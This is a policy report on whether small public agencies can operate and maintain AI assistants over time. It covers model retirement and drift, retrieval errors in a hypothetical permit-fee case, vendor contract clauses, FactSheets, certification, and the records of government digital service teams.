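# Can Small Public Agencies Safely Operate and Maintain AI Systems Over Time?

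## What running an AI assistant asks of a small public agency

An AI assistant is software built on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that answers questions, drafts or summarises documents, or carries out simple tasks. Governments of every size now use them. *GovChat*, a study based on public records requests, catalogues deployments by 53 federal agencies, 50 states and 77 local governments in the United States. In Britain, the central government's digital team opened an assistant called GOV.UK Chat to all users of its app in May 2026 (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). That team has data scientists, content designers and engineers. It is much less clear whether a town, court or water district with few or no technical staff can keep an assistant accurate, secure and correctable for years after launch.

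### Which agencies are small

A small agency is a public body, whatever its population or budget, with too few technical staff to give any one system a full-time team. For example, a county of 100,000 people is small if its ten technicians look after all its systems.

No official statistic sorts public bodies by technical staff, so the number of small agencies has to be estimated from counts of governments and from surveys. The Census Bureau's *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026) lists 91,438 local governments in the United States in 2025: 3,031 counties, 19,489 municipalities, 16,184 townships, 12,535 independent school districts and 40,199 special districts, which typically run a single service such as water supply or fire protection. The Census Bureau's *America a Nation of Small Towns* (2020) reports that about 76% of municipalities had fewer than 5,000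 residents in 2019, and almost 42% of those had fewer than 500. The share below 5,000 was still about 75% in 2025, according to ProximityOne's *America's City Population Characteristics & Trends* (2026).

Surveys give a rough idea of the staffing behind those counts. When a nonprofit surveyed 200 small local governments in Washington State in 2015, most had no dedicated IT staff, Government Technology reported. Small water facilities may have four or five employees, possibly none with IT skills, according to StateScoop. Counties are better off, but the National Association of Counties' *2026 County CIO Insights* (2026) reports that 48% of those that answered its survey have ten or fewer full-time IT staff. The survey went to chief information officers and other IT executives, so it probably missed counties that have neither. Most American local governments probably fit the definition, although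 nobody has counted them.

In the smallest towns, technology work falls to whichever staff are already there. Alton Henley's *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own* (Route Fifty, 2026) describes the clerk-treasurer of an Indiana town of 1,200 who runs payroll, utility billing and building permits, takes the council minutes, and is in effect also the town's technology officer. Henley points out that little is known about such towns. The main 2024 survey of AI in local government drew 635 responses, 12 of them from places with fewer than 5,000 people.

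The limited evidence suggests that local governments have started using AI before preparing for it. In the NACo survey, 34% of counties already used generative AI and another 23% planned to within a year. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) surveyed 35 people, mostly senior staff in Pennsylvania townships and boroughs. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly, more than a quarter did so through free personal accounts, and most worked without an AI policy. Half named a lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible use, more than named money. The sample is small and self-selected.

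### The parts of an assistant and who controls them

An AI assistant that answers questions about an agency's services has at least five parts, often six, and different organisations control them. GOV.UK Chat is a useful example because the British government has published a detailed technical record of it, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, dated October 2025. The right-hand column of the table gives the usual position of a small agency that buys a managed service, meaning an assistant that a vendor hosts, updates and supports under contract.

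| Part | What it does | Who controls it in GOV.UK Chat | Who controls it in a managed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Composes the answer | Anthropic trains it; Amazon hosts it | The model provider |
| Instructions | Standing text that sets what the model should answer, refuse and cite | The government team | The vendor, with some settings open to the agency |
| Retrieval | Looks up relevant passages and passes them to the model | The government team, using Amazon's search software | The vendor |
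| Agency documents | Supply the facts | Government publishers | The agency |
| Interface | Takes the question and shows the answer | The government team, through its own app | The vendor, through a chat window on the agency's website |
| Links to other systems | Let the assistant look up or change records elsewhere | None that act for the user | The vendor and the other system's supplier, with the agency's permission |

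Much of the later trouble starts with retrieval, the step in which the software finds text for the model to answer from. This step is needed because the model's training data are old and general, and do not reliably include a given town's fees. The software keeps an index, a searchable copy of the agency's documents cut into short passages. DSIT reports that the GOV.UK Chat index covers about 100,000 web pages in roughly 700,000 passages. For each question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and sends them to the model with the question and the instructions. The model writes an answer from them, a further pass through a language model checks the answer's tone and quality, and the user sees the result with links to the source pages.

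The British team controls nearly everything except the model and the machines it runs on. A small agency with a managed service controls only its own documents and perhaps a few settings, but it is still accountable to residents for the whole assistant.

Linking an assistant to other systems adds suppliers. *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) describes Mari, a public assistant that Maricopa County, Arizona, launched in June 2026. Mari combines IBM's conversational software with Esri's mapping tools. A resident can give an address and ask for the nearest facility of a certain type. A wrong answer could come from the model, the county's text, the map data, or the step that turns an address into a point on the map. The county tested 11,000 prompts before launch, and a town with one clerk could not test that many by hand.

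### Four uses, sorted by what an error does

The same model can sit behind very different uses, and the harm from a mistake depends mostly on who sees it first.

When staff use an AI assistant for drafting, the employee who requested the text reads it first. A clerk who asks for a draft notice or a summary of a 100-page state funding update can correct it before it leaves the office. This check is weaker for summaries than for letters, because the employee has to go back to the original to spot an omission, which is the work the summary was meant to avoid.

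Meeting notes look similar but become a record. If an assistant attributes a commitment to the wrong council member, the people who were in the room are best able to notice, and only while they remember what was said. Someone who relies on the minutes a year later has no reason to doubt them. Writing, summarising and note-taking were the main uses in the Pennsylvania survey by Silva and colleagues, so this is how most small agencies use AI now.

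When an assistant answers the public's questions, no employee checks the answer before it reaches the resident, who may act on it the same day. Government Digital Service, which has a well-staffed team, raised its assistant's accuracy from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%, according to its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published government content, and many of the failures were answers that covered only part of a question. Residents asked Mari more than 12,000 questions in roughly its first three months, according to Quinlan. An assistant with that traffic and 90% accuracy would give about 1,200 answers that fell short in some way, and no employee would ever read most of them.

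Agents are assistants that act in other systems, for example by booking an inspection, changing an address or issuing a refund. An agent's error alters a record or moves money before anyone has read its output, and fixing it means undoing the action as well as correcting the text. Maricopa's mapping lookups only read data, so a fault there produces only a wrong answer. The Government Digital Service was experimenting with agents in early 2026.

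### Why the work continues after launch

An AI assistant can be very cheap to launch. Covington, Kentucky, spent under $200 on the initial deployment of its website chatbot, Clive, according to an article by Katryna Peart for ICMA, the association of city and county managers. But an assistant that answers correctly at launch can later give wrong answers even if nobody at the agency changes it. A change in an assistant's behaviour or accuracy after launch is called drift, and it can come from a new model version, changed documents or changed use.

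Providers retire model versions quickly. The British record named the exact version in service in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic withdrew it from its own platforms on 15 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4* gives its last day on Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosts GOV.UK Chat, as 14 October 2026, one year and one week after the government published the record. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its generally available models, and will shut down GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on 11 December 2026. An agency therefore has to work to its suppliers' timetable. It may also learn of a retirement late, because an agency that buys from a vendor is usually not the model provider's customer and will hear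 the news only if the vendor passes it on.

A replacement model is often better overall but still different in ways that matter. The Government Digital Service attributes part of its gain in accuracy to newer models, but it found them slower, with an average wait of 10.7 seconds. Replacements can also break the surrounding software. Recent Claude models return an error if a program sets "temperature", which controls how varied the output is, to anything but its default. Both companies advise customers to test a replacement before switching. The tools for testing change too, and OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on 30 November 2026.

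Documents change more often than models, and so do the questions people ask. Parker (2026), in *Researchers Examine How AI Chatbots Are Shaping Government Operations*, summarises interviews with officials from 22 US state agencies. Many used chatbot logs to find unanswered questions. Some found that the public used different words from the official ones, so they revised their web pages as well as the chatbot. Most of the projects were too new to provide much evidence about long-term effects. The British team behind GOV.UK Chat has taken on much more work. According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), it has largely rebuilt its system since the first prototype in July 2023, and tests both the separate components and the whole system during development.

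### One permit fee over a year

A hypothetical town of 4,000 people has a vendor's assistant on its website. In January, a resident asks what a fence permit costs. The retrieval software finds the right line in the town's fee schedule, the model correctly answers "$75", and a link to the schedule appears underneath.

In April the council votes to raise the fee to $90 from 1 July, and the clerk posts the new schedule. There are now several ways to be wrong:

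- The assistant may say $90 in May, when the fee is still $75, because the retrieved passage leaves out the starting date.
- It may still say $75 in July, because the vendor's software copies the town's website only once a month. GOV.UK Chat avoids this fault with an automatic message that updates the index whenever an editor publishes or changes a page.
- The old schedule may remain on the site as a separate file. Retrieval then returns both figures, and the model has to choose between them.

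In the ICMA article, Peart advises that tools should draw only on adopted, current policies, which means the clerk has to keep drafts and outdated material out of the documents the tools use.

In September the model provider retires the version the assistant uses. If the vendor has missed the date, the assistant stops answering, and the failure is obvious. More likely, the vendor has already switched to a newer version, and the problem is harder to notice. The fee schedule lists one fee for houses and another for businesses. The old model gave both, but the new one gives shorter answers and quotes only the fee for houses. A shop owner now gets the wrong fee, even though the town's documents haven't changed.

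In November a contractor redesigns the website and moves the fee schedule to a new address. The assistant may keep quoting the correct fee from its stored copy but give a dead link, so the resident can no longer check it. Or the index may drop the page, and the assistant may instead retrieve the next closest match, a newsletter from the previous year that mentions a $75 fence permit.

The clerk knows when the fee changes, the vendor knows when the model changes, and the web contractor knows when the page moves. Unless someone is assigned to ask the assistant the fence question again after each of these changes, a resident at the counter will probably be the first to notice a wrong answer. A test set, which is a fixed list of questions with known good answers, makes this check quick. It also needs upkeep, because when the fee changes on 1 July, the answer in the test set becomes wrong too,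 and only someone who follows the council's decisions can correct it.

### What counts as safe

Every assistant of this kind makes errors, so a definition of safety that required perfection would rule them all out. The British government warns users that GOV.UK Chat can make mistakes, and DSIT accepts that nobody can guarantee the assistant will resist every attempt to trick it. An agency operates an assistant safely if the agency meets three conditions that an outsider could test.

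The agency has to find and correct errors before serious harm builds up. The longer an error lasts, the more people it misleads. If five people a week ask about fence permits, a wrong fee misleads five people in a week and 260 in a year. The tolerable delay also depends on how much harm the error could do. A wrong fee costs a resident $15 and causes some annoyance, while a wrong appeal deadline could lead to someone losing their home. The test is to take a known error and ask when it began, when the agency noticed it, and how many people received the wrong answer. An agency that cannot answer these questions does not meet the condition.

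Running an assistant includes protecting the data that people type into it. GOV.UK Chat rejects any question in which it detects a phone number, email address or card number, and the team keeps questions and answers for 12 months. Quinlan reports that Maricopa limits access to designated staff and deletes conversations after roughly 13 months. A small agency should be able to say what personal data its own assistant rejects, who can see the conversations and how long they are kept. It cannot do this when employees paste residents' details into free personal accounts.

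To switch the assistant off without losing the service, the agency needs a fallback, such as a phone line or a plain web page listing the fees. In the state agencies that Parker describes, chatbots run alongside the older channels, so the fallback already exists. An agency can lose it if it cuts the phone line because the chatbot seems to work well enough, or if the only employee who knows how to do the work by hand retires.

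There are four main proposals for how a small agency could meet these conditions year after year. It could buy a managed service and leave hosting, updates and support to a vendor that does the same work for many customers. It could employ technical staff to test the assistant, fix it and question the vendor's claims. It could join a shared service that a central government, a consortium or a lead agency runs for many agencies. Or it could limit assistants to work that an employee can check before anyone relies on it, and do without the public chatbots and agents that need the most monitoring.

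## The case for buying a managed service

Small agencies already rent most of their software. A town with no engineers can still have reliable email and payroll, because a company hosts both, repairs them at night and updates them when tax rules change. Supporters of managed services would treat an AI assistant the same way. A town of 1,200 cannot afford to hire a machine-learning engineer, and its clerk-treasurer is not going to become one, but the town can pay a small share of the cost of an engineer who works for a vendor.

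The argument depends on how much of the work is the same for every customer. When a model provider retires a version, someone has to test the replacement, rewrite any instructions that no longer work and fix whatever else breaks. If 200 towns each ran their own assistant, they would do this work 200 times, while a vendor that served all of them would do most of it once. If the vendor hired an engineer for this at, say, $200,000 a year, each town's share would be $1,000. The vendor can spread the cost of security fixes and retrieval software upkeep in the same way.

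Better and cheaper models strengthen the case. Newer models helped make GOV.UK Chat more accurate, and a vendor's customers can get similar gains without rebuilding anything themselves. The price of using a model of any given quality has also fallen steeply, so a small budget buys more than it did two years ago.

Small governments get advice close to this position from their own profession. Peart's article for ICMA notes that they often contract out their IT support already. She recommends that they start with AI tools inside the office software they already use, try them internally before offering anything to the public, and avoid large custom contracts without a clear justification. She would judge the results by staff time saved. That is easy to measure, but an assistant that quickly drafted inaccurate notices would score well on it.

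### How a contract can stand in for missing staff

An agency without engineers can still require a vendor's engineers to do specific tasks, and the fence-permit example shows which tasks matter. In that town, the fee, the model and the web page all changed within a year, and nobody was responsible for retesting the assistant with the same question.

In an acceptance test, the agency tries the vendor's product on questions of its own before paying in full. The clerk writes down perhaps a hundred questions that residents ask at the counter, with the correct answers, and the town accepts the assistant only if enough of its answers match. A sales demonstration is no substitute for this test, because the vendor picks the questions. WMATA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms* (2026), the standard terms of the Washington, DC, transit agency, require contractors to test their AI for reliability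 and fitness for purpose before supplying it. But the contractor does that testing, and a small agency is better protected by a test it can mark itself. The agency can later reuse the same questions as the test set.

A change-notice clause requires the vendor to warn the agency before switching to a new model, and preferably to rerun the agency's questions on the new version first. In the example, a warning in September would have prompted the clerk to check the fee for businesses. The National Law Review advises customers to make vendors disclose model updates and other material changes. The model provider's timetable limits how much warning the vendor can give. Anthropic's minimum notice is 60 days, so a vendor that spends a month on its own tests may be able to give a town only 30. WMATA requires each order to list the AI technology in the product, and the contractor guarantees that the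 product depends on no other. A vendor that swapped in an unlisted model would therefore break the contract, although it could argue that a new version of a listed model is the same item.

Access to logs lets the agency investigate an error. The California Department of General Services' *State Model Generative AI Special Provisions*, a set of clauses for state contracts, give the state free access to security logs and figures on response times. Those logs help trace an intrusion, but they do not show what the assistant told people. A separate California clause requires the contractor to hand over the generated text on request. This right is more valuable to a town, because without the conversations it cannot count how many people were told the wrong fee.

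Public contracts now commonly limit the use of data. WMATA forbids contractors to use its data to train or improve any AI model without its written consent. California treats the state's prompts, and the text a model generates from them, as state data. The *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, a draft from the GSA, which buys for much of the US federal government, would also restrict when a contractor's employees may read government data. A small agency has almost no way to check whether a vendor obeys such limits, so they work mainly by making the vendor liable if a breach comes to light.

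An accuracy target gives the agency grounds to withhold payment or decline to renew. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a nonprofit that advises governments on buying, lists missing performance benchmarks as a sign of a contract that traps the buyer. It recommends a short first term, with renewal dependent on results. The City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026), a contract between a city in Washington State and an AI company, shows how hard such a target is to write. Govstream has to give Everett the means to monitor accuracy, through measures that include false positive rates, mean squared error and human judgment scores. Most of these suit software that sorts or predicts. A false positive rate makes sense for a tool that flags incomplete applications, but an answer about fence permits is neither a positive nor a negative, so a person has to read and grade it. The clause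 also doesn't set a score that Govstream must reach.

Even a clear accuracy target is of little use if the test has too few questions. Suppose an assistant answers 45 of 50 questions correctly, a score of 90%. If the questions are a random sample of what residents ask, its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 79% and 96%. With 180 correct out of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 93%. A town that set a target of 90% and tested with 50 questions could easily reject a good vendor or keep a poor one.

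The right to audit lets the agency, or someone it hires, inspect the vendor's work. Everett's contract allows the city to examine Govstream's processes and documents. Govstream must provide the necessary staff and records at no extra charge and keep the records for at least seven years after the final payment. Everett still has to supply an auditor who knows what to look for. The City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms*, an exhibit to the contract, also require Govstream to investigate incidents and switch off any AI feature at the city's request.

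### Who can get these terms

Everett is paying $460,000 over two years, which gives it some bargaining power. A town that follows ICMA's advice will more often buy an assistant inside its existing office software, on the vendor's standard terms. For off-the-shelf products, the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* recommends comparing those terms with the agency's requirements to find the gaps. This helps, but a town that finds a gap can usually only accept it or buy something else. So agencies probably have the least control over the contract when they make the cheapest and simplest purchases.

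Large buyers also meet resistance to their contract terms. *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), from the Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, objects that the GSA's AI clause is too broad and may discourage contractors from using AI. The GSA had already decided to take more time and gather more comments. If contractors contest even the federal government's terms, a town that spends a few thousand dollars a year has little chance of changing a vendor's terms on its own.

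The Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic demands for accuracy or transparency can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail, and that even the strictest contract does not eliminate risk.

### The GovAI Coalition's templates

Small agencies do not have to write their own contract clauses. The GovAI Coalition began publishing free templates in March 2024. The coalition is a group of American public agencies that San José city staff help to run, and it has since grown to more than 600 public-sector organisations. Two of its documents are the most useful to a buyer.

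The Vendor Agreement is an addendum that an agency attaches to its contract. According to the GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), it contains ten provisions that bind the vendor, including requirements for performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. Everett's AI terms cover most of the same subjects, so at least one vendor has accepted provisions of this kind. The agreement also requires the vendor to complete the Coalition's other main document, the AI FactSheet, and keep it up to date.

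The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a form on which vendors describe their product. They have to explain what data they tested it on, how well it performs, what errors it makes and under what conditions, and how a customer can monitor it in use. One question addresses drift by requiring vendors to state how often they update the model and whether a customer can stay on the old version. A vendor that builds on another company's model can offer the old version only until that company retires it.

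The form is better than the answers vendors give on it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and public employees. Of the FactSheets, 21 reported no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Some of the rest gave a number with no way to interpret it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported tests used publicly available data, so an agency could not compare one product with another. Vendors did better at explaining what their products were for, and 16 earned the top score on that point.

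Vendors said little partly because completed FactSheets are public, or may become so through records requests, and companies told the researchers that they feared giving their methods to competitors. Vendors that build on another company's model also often do not know how it was trained. The Coalition's review mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether its claims are true. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using the FactSheet to open a conversation with the vendor, and relying on audits, pilots and tests to judge quality. A clerk who sees a blank under performance can ask the vendor for that figure before signing.

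### What security certification covers

Because vendors disclose so little about performance, agencies rely on certificates. The researchers found that agencies often treat SOC 2 and ISO standards as a sign that a vendor is competent. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against set criteria. These always include security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the reliability of its processing. The auditor checks, for example, whether former employees lose their access and whether the company reviews changes to its software. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a system for managing information security.

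These reports are valuable to a small agency, which could not inspect a vendor's data centre itself. They address data protection, one of the three conditions for safe operation, but are little help with accuracy. A vendor could hold both certificates while its assistant quoted every resident the wrong permit fee, because no auditor compares the answers with the town's fee schedule. A newer standard, ISO 42001, covers how a company manages its AI work, but certification doesn't involve testing the answers either. Kuehnert and colleagues found no comparable certification for how a model behaves or whether it suits a particular use.

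### Costs, usage and results so far

Riverside, California, has published some of the most useful figures. The city has more than 300,000 residents and a chief innovation officer, so it is better equipped than most of the agencies this report covers. Its assistant, Rivy, costs about $50,000 a year, according to TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026). People who call 311, the city's non-emergency number, press 1 for an employee or 2 for Rivy, which answers questions, takes service requests and checks for power outages. Rivy had handled 8,919 calls and city operators had answered about 129,000, so about 93% of the calls went to a person.

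That measured share is easy to misread because TechSpot does not give the period for either count. If the operators' total covers more months than Rivy's, the comparison exaggerates how strongly callers prefer people. If Rivy's count covers one year, each call cost the city about $5.60. Whether that saves money depends on what an operator's call costs and how many of Rivy's callers got what they needed.

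Nobody has reported that last figure. When someone asked how accurate Rivy was, the answer was that about 75% of its callers stayed with it, while the rest went to a live operator. That is a poor measure of accuracy, because callers have no reason to ask for a person after a confident wrong answer and may still want one after a correct answer.

A local newspaper learned more about the quality of Rivy's answers by asking it a handful of questions. Raincross Gazette's *Riverside Introduces New AI Assistant to Website* reports that the website version did well on the city's history and on where to see public art. It found no events for the coming weekend and declined to discuss an exhibit downtown. When asked about a lost dog, it suggested asking about meetings or events. The test was informal, and the city may have improved Rivy since. But a clerk in a much smaller town could run the same test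 before signing a contract, because it takes no technical skill.

The evidence from Central Oregon consists of staff impressions. Franke (2026), in *AI Chatbots Assist With Central Oregon Government Work*, reports that local officials credit chatbots with saving hours of staff time. Employees use them to search documents, summarise emails, draft press releases and rewrite website text. The officials are cautious about where to use AI next. Their accounts are believable because language models do these tasks well and employees can see the output. But the officials chose the tools, so they may overestimate the benefits, and checking a draft can take up some of the time saved in writing it.

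Police departments are buying voice assistants on similar grounds. La Mesa's system is meant to shorten waits, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *La Mesa Police launch AI assistant for non-emergency calls* (2026). Hanna's *Santa Maria police will use AI for non-emergency calls* (2026) reports that the police chief in Santa Maria, also in California, accepted that the technology could make errors but said that other cities had used it successfully. Asking other cities is sensible, but their answers are weak evidence if they also relied on impressions.

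There is even less evidence from places closer in size to a typical small agency. ICMA describes Lebanon, New Hampshire, a city of about 14,000 that has explored narrow uses of AI without an innovation team or a major purchase. Covington's chatbot carries a notice that its answers are for information only and have no legal authority, which may protect the city from a lawsuit but doesn't help a resident who acts on a wrong answer.

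These deployments show that smaller governments can buy and launch assistants for a few hundred dollars to a few hundred thousand, and that some residents will use them. They provide very little evidence about whether the answers are still right two years later, as the managed service is supposed to ensure.

### Can a small agency judge its vendor?

The main objection to managed services is that an agency that cannot run an assistant may not be able to tell whether its vendor runs it well. Payroll is a misleading comparison because employees notice when their pay is wrong and complain within days, while a resident who is told the wrong fee may never find out. A vendor can therefore neglect an assistant for a long time before the agency notices.

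Some of the evidence supports the objection. The *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, a form from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics, covers model transparency, bias testing, security and training data. It lists five roles for completing the assessment, and in a small town one or two people would have to fill them all. A finance specialist in a city of roughly 20,000 told Kuehnert and colleagues, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know only how a product solved the problem. That is reasonable, but it lets the vendor define what counts as solved. Large governments have difficulty too. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has told four large federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, to start systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. New York City has a large technology staff, but its chatbot still gave businesses wrong advice about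 the law.

Supporters reply that the agency can itself do the most important part of judging a vendor, which is checking the assistant's answers. A town clerk knows better than any engineer whether the assistant has quoted the right fence fee, and with a test set the clerk can catch a bad model update without understanding how the model works. Certification can cover much of the security assessment. The GovAI Coalition offers templates with contract clauses, a hub for AI contracts, a buyer's guide to generative AI tools and a guide to measuring performance.

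Outside testers could do some of the remaining work, such as trying to trick the assistant into revealing data or checking that the vendor's own tests are fair. Several small agencies could share the cost. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that governments also tell one another how their vendors have performed. States could do more of the evaluation centrally. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that states adopt standard AI contract clauses and require a fact sheet from vendors to win or renew a contract. Ontario already keeps a list of approved AI vendors for its public bodies.

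This reply is convincing for an assistant with a narrow job, such as answering questions from a town's published pages. It is weaker for an agent that changes records, because a clerk would have to test its actions across several systems as well as read its answers. Outside tests also go out of date when the model changes, so an agency has to pay for them repeatedly. The templates also require staff: the GovAI Coalition expects legal, procurement and IT employees to adapt the Vendor Agreement, and a chief AI officer or equivalent to review the FactSheet. In the smallest towns, all of this work falls to the clerk, who also handles payroll and council minutes and may have only an hour for it.

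## The case for in-house technical staff

Advocates of in-house staff would hire someone to do this work. Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, argues in the interview *5 questions for Jennifer Pahlka* (2025) that government should keep using contractors but cannot outsource "our own understanding of what's possible and what we need". Veterans of Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) take a similar view. One of them, Tom Loosemore, told MPs in 2018 that the team had wanted civil servants to own the design of services, with policy, operations and technology staff working together, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

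The case for in-house technical staff is that an agency knows better than its vendor what its service should do. A vendor can read a town's fee schedule, but only the town can decide whether a resident who cuts hair at home pays the household fee or the business fee for a fence. An employee who understands both the rule and the software can turn that decision into an instruction for the software and a question to test it with. Without such an employee, the resident is charged whichever fee the vendor's software happens to apply.

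Permanent staff may also cost less than contractors. DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025) found that the average digital contractor in British central government costs three times as much a year as a permanent employee, though these averages may compare different jobs. Even at that ratio, a contractor is cheaper for an agency that needs less than a third of a full-time person. A town with one narrow assistant may well need less than that.

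### Building, operating and buying

Technical staff can build a system, operate it, or help the agency buy it well. A small agency needs very different amounts of each skill.

Building means designing a system and writing or assembling its software. GDS built GOV.UK Chat in this sense, although it rents the model. Building usually takes the most people and is the job an agency can most easily leave to a vendor.

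Operating an AI system means keeping it correct after launch. Suppose a resident complains that the assistant quoted the old $75 fee for a fence permit. An operator checks the log to see which passage the retrieval software found. If it found last year's fee schedule, the town has to remove the old file. If it found the right passage but the model still gave the wrong fee, the vendor has to change the instructions or the model. A clerk who cannot check this can only report that the answer was wrong, and the town and the vendor may each wait for the other to fix it.

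A competent buyer knows what to ask for, tests what arrives and refuses to pay for work that fails. British MPs call such a buyer an "intelligent customer". Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address long-standing digital procurement issues* reports that in 2025 a committee of MPs blamed repeated delays and overspending in large digital programmes on government's struggle to act as an intelligent customer. In DSIT's survey of public bodies, only 28% of respondents thought their organisation had enough capability to monitor suppliers and improve their performance.

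Some of the best evidence that agencies need technical skill to buy software well comes from Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2023, 29 states found that their software was checking whether each household qualified, when the rules required a check on each person. About 500,000 people, mostly children, wrongly lost their coverage for a time. *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*, a Communications of the ACM article by researchers who have worked with state agencies, attributes errors like this partly to a lack of staff who could read the code or query the data. In one state, employees suspected that a change had introduced errors, but they had only anecdotes, which the vendor dismissed. The researchers then found a widespread pattern in the data that only a bug could explain.

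The article does not compare the 29 states with the other 21, so it cannot show that in-house technologists would have prevented the error. It does describe in detail what happened at another state agency without them. The agency hired a contractor to run online advertising for its services and saw the results through the contractor's dashboard. It employed marketing and social services experts but nobody with a technical background. When it tried to collect the data itself, staff dropped records while merging tables, and some figures were wrong by a factor of 1,000. A town that has negotiated access to its assistant's logs also needs someone who can use them.

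### The failure and repair of HealthCare.gov

The US government's health insurance website is a well-known example of both poor contracting and rapid repair. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies, according to HHS OIG's *Federal Marketplace Inadequacies in Contract Planning and Procurement*. The site launched on 1 October 2013 and immediately had outages and faults.

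The health department's inspector general interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors about what had gone wrong (HHS OIG, 2017). It called the lack of clear leadership the most critical failing. CMS also spent so long on policy that it left too little time to develop the site, and it managed the main development contract badly. Several people warned that the project was in trouble, but managers either did not hear the warnings or did not act on them.

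The repair took two months. CMS staff, contractors and outside experts worked as one team, measured the site's performance and focused on the most important faults. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan.

Contractors did much of the repair as well as the original work, so a large part of the improvement probably came from better direction. That supports having competent buyers. But more engineers alone would not have saved the launch, because the people who saw the problems could not stop it. A technician in a small agency will face the same difficulty if the mayor has already announced the chatbot. The job has to come with the authority to delay a launch or switch a system off.

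### The record of digital service teams

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic have set up central teams of technologists to build services and improve how agencies buy them.

GDS, founded in 2011, is the largest of them. By 2019 it had more than 800 staff, according to Computer Weekly. In the 2015 spending review, the government gave it £450 million to last until 2020 and expected at least £3.5 billion of savings in return. Its GOV.UK website replaced 1,882 sites within three years, DSIT reports, and is still the government's main site.

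Computer Weekly's *NAO criticises GDS IT savings method* reports that the independent National Audit Office (NAO) found errors in how GDS calculated the savings, and that GDS corrected one total to £91 million. The NAO was more confident about a group of savings worth over £60 million in 2013–14, which included those from GOV.UK. GDS's identity-checking service, Verify, did much worse. It missed all its targets, and its expected benefits fell from £873 million to £217 million, according to ITPro's *Government 'must focus on replacing legacy IT systems'*.

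The US government set up two teams in 2014, the year after HealthCare.gov failed. The US Digital Service (USDS) worked from the White House budget office, mostly on high-profile public services. 18F, in the General Services Administration (GSA), charged other agencies for its help. In April 2021 USDS had 180 employees and 18F about 120, according to GAO's *Digital Service Programs Need to Consistently Coordinate on Developing Guidance for Agencies* (2021).

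In 2016, GAO's *Digital Service Programs* reported survey results from project managers at agencies that 18F and USDS had helped. Of the 26 who rated 18F, 23 were satisfied, as were all nine who rated USDS. Their satisfaction is some evidence of quality, but it does not show whether a project saved money or whether a good contractor would have done just as well. By its own estimate, USDS's work at the Social Security Administration will save $285 million in infrastructure costs over five years. GAO also asked for measures of USDS's overall results, but in May 2024, nearly eight years later, the budget office repeated that it would take no further action on the request.

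18F struggled to cover its costs. It grew from 33 staff to 201 in about two years and lost $31.66 million by mid-2016, according to GSA's inspector general (GSA OIG, 2016). Its staff spent slightly more than half their time on work they could not bill to clients, such as outreach, branding and an internal timekeeping system. It later came closer to breaking even, losing $3.2 million in 2020 on revenue of about $30 million, according to GAO.

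18F taught public bodies, including state and local governments, how to hire and supervise vendors, which would be especially useful to small agencies. Communications of the ACM quotes Waldo Jaquith, a former 18F technical lead, as saying that this teaching let good practice "expand sustainably". If he is right, some of the benefit should have outlasted the team, although client surveys and project savings would not show it.

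Evidence on city and county teams is thinner and comes mainly from large places. DSIT says Southwark Council in London developed an app to help prevent falls among elderly residents, with support from a neighbouring council and a hospital trust. In Arizona, Maricopa County tested its assistant heavily before launch, but the county has more than four million residents. These cases suggest that local government can do technical work well when it has enough people or partners, but they provide little evidence about a town with one technician.

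### What happened when political support ended

GDS lost momentum after its main sponsor, the minister Francis Maude, left the Cabinet Office in 2015 and senior officials departed. By 2019, a committee of MPs had concluded that GDS had "lost its way", according to Global Government Forum's *UK’s digital strategy has lost momentum, say MPs*. The government moved GDS to another department in July 2024, and MPs later found that the disruption had delayed its plans. Trendall (2026) reports in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* that two years after that move, a new prime minister broke up the department and announced a third home for GDS.

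The American teams fared worse. GSA eliminated 18F, which had around 90 employees, overnight at the end of February 2025. The director of its parent division told staff in a 1am email that the office was "non-critical", according to Nextgov's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025). *GSA shutting down 18F was 'retaliation' by DOGE, former staff claim* (Heckman, 2025) reports that 80 former employees appealed in May, arguing that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting effort, had unlawfully targeted them. The administration had meanwhile turned USDS into DOGE's base. More than 20 of USDS's technical staff resigned and another 40 lost their jobs, according to Communications of the ACM.

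Recent AI hires elsewhere in the federal government were also easier to dismiss because many were still on probation when the cuts began. About a quarter of the government's AI-specific job listings dated from 2024 or later, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*.

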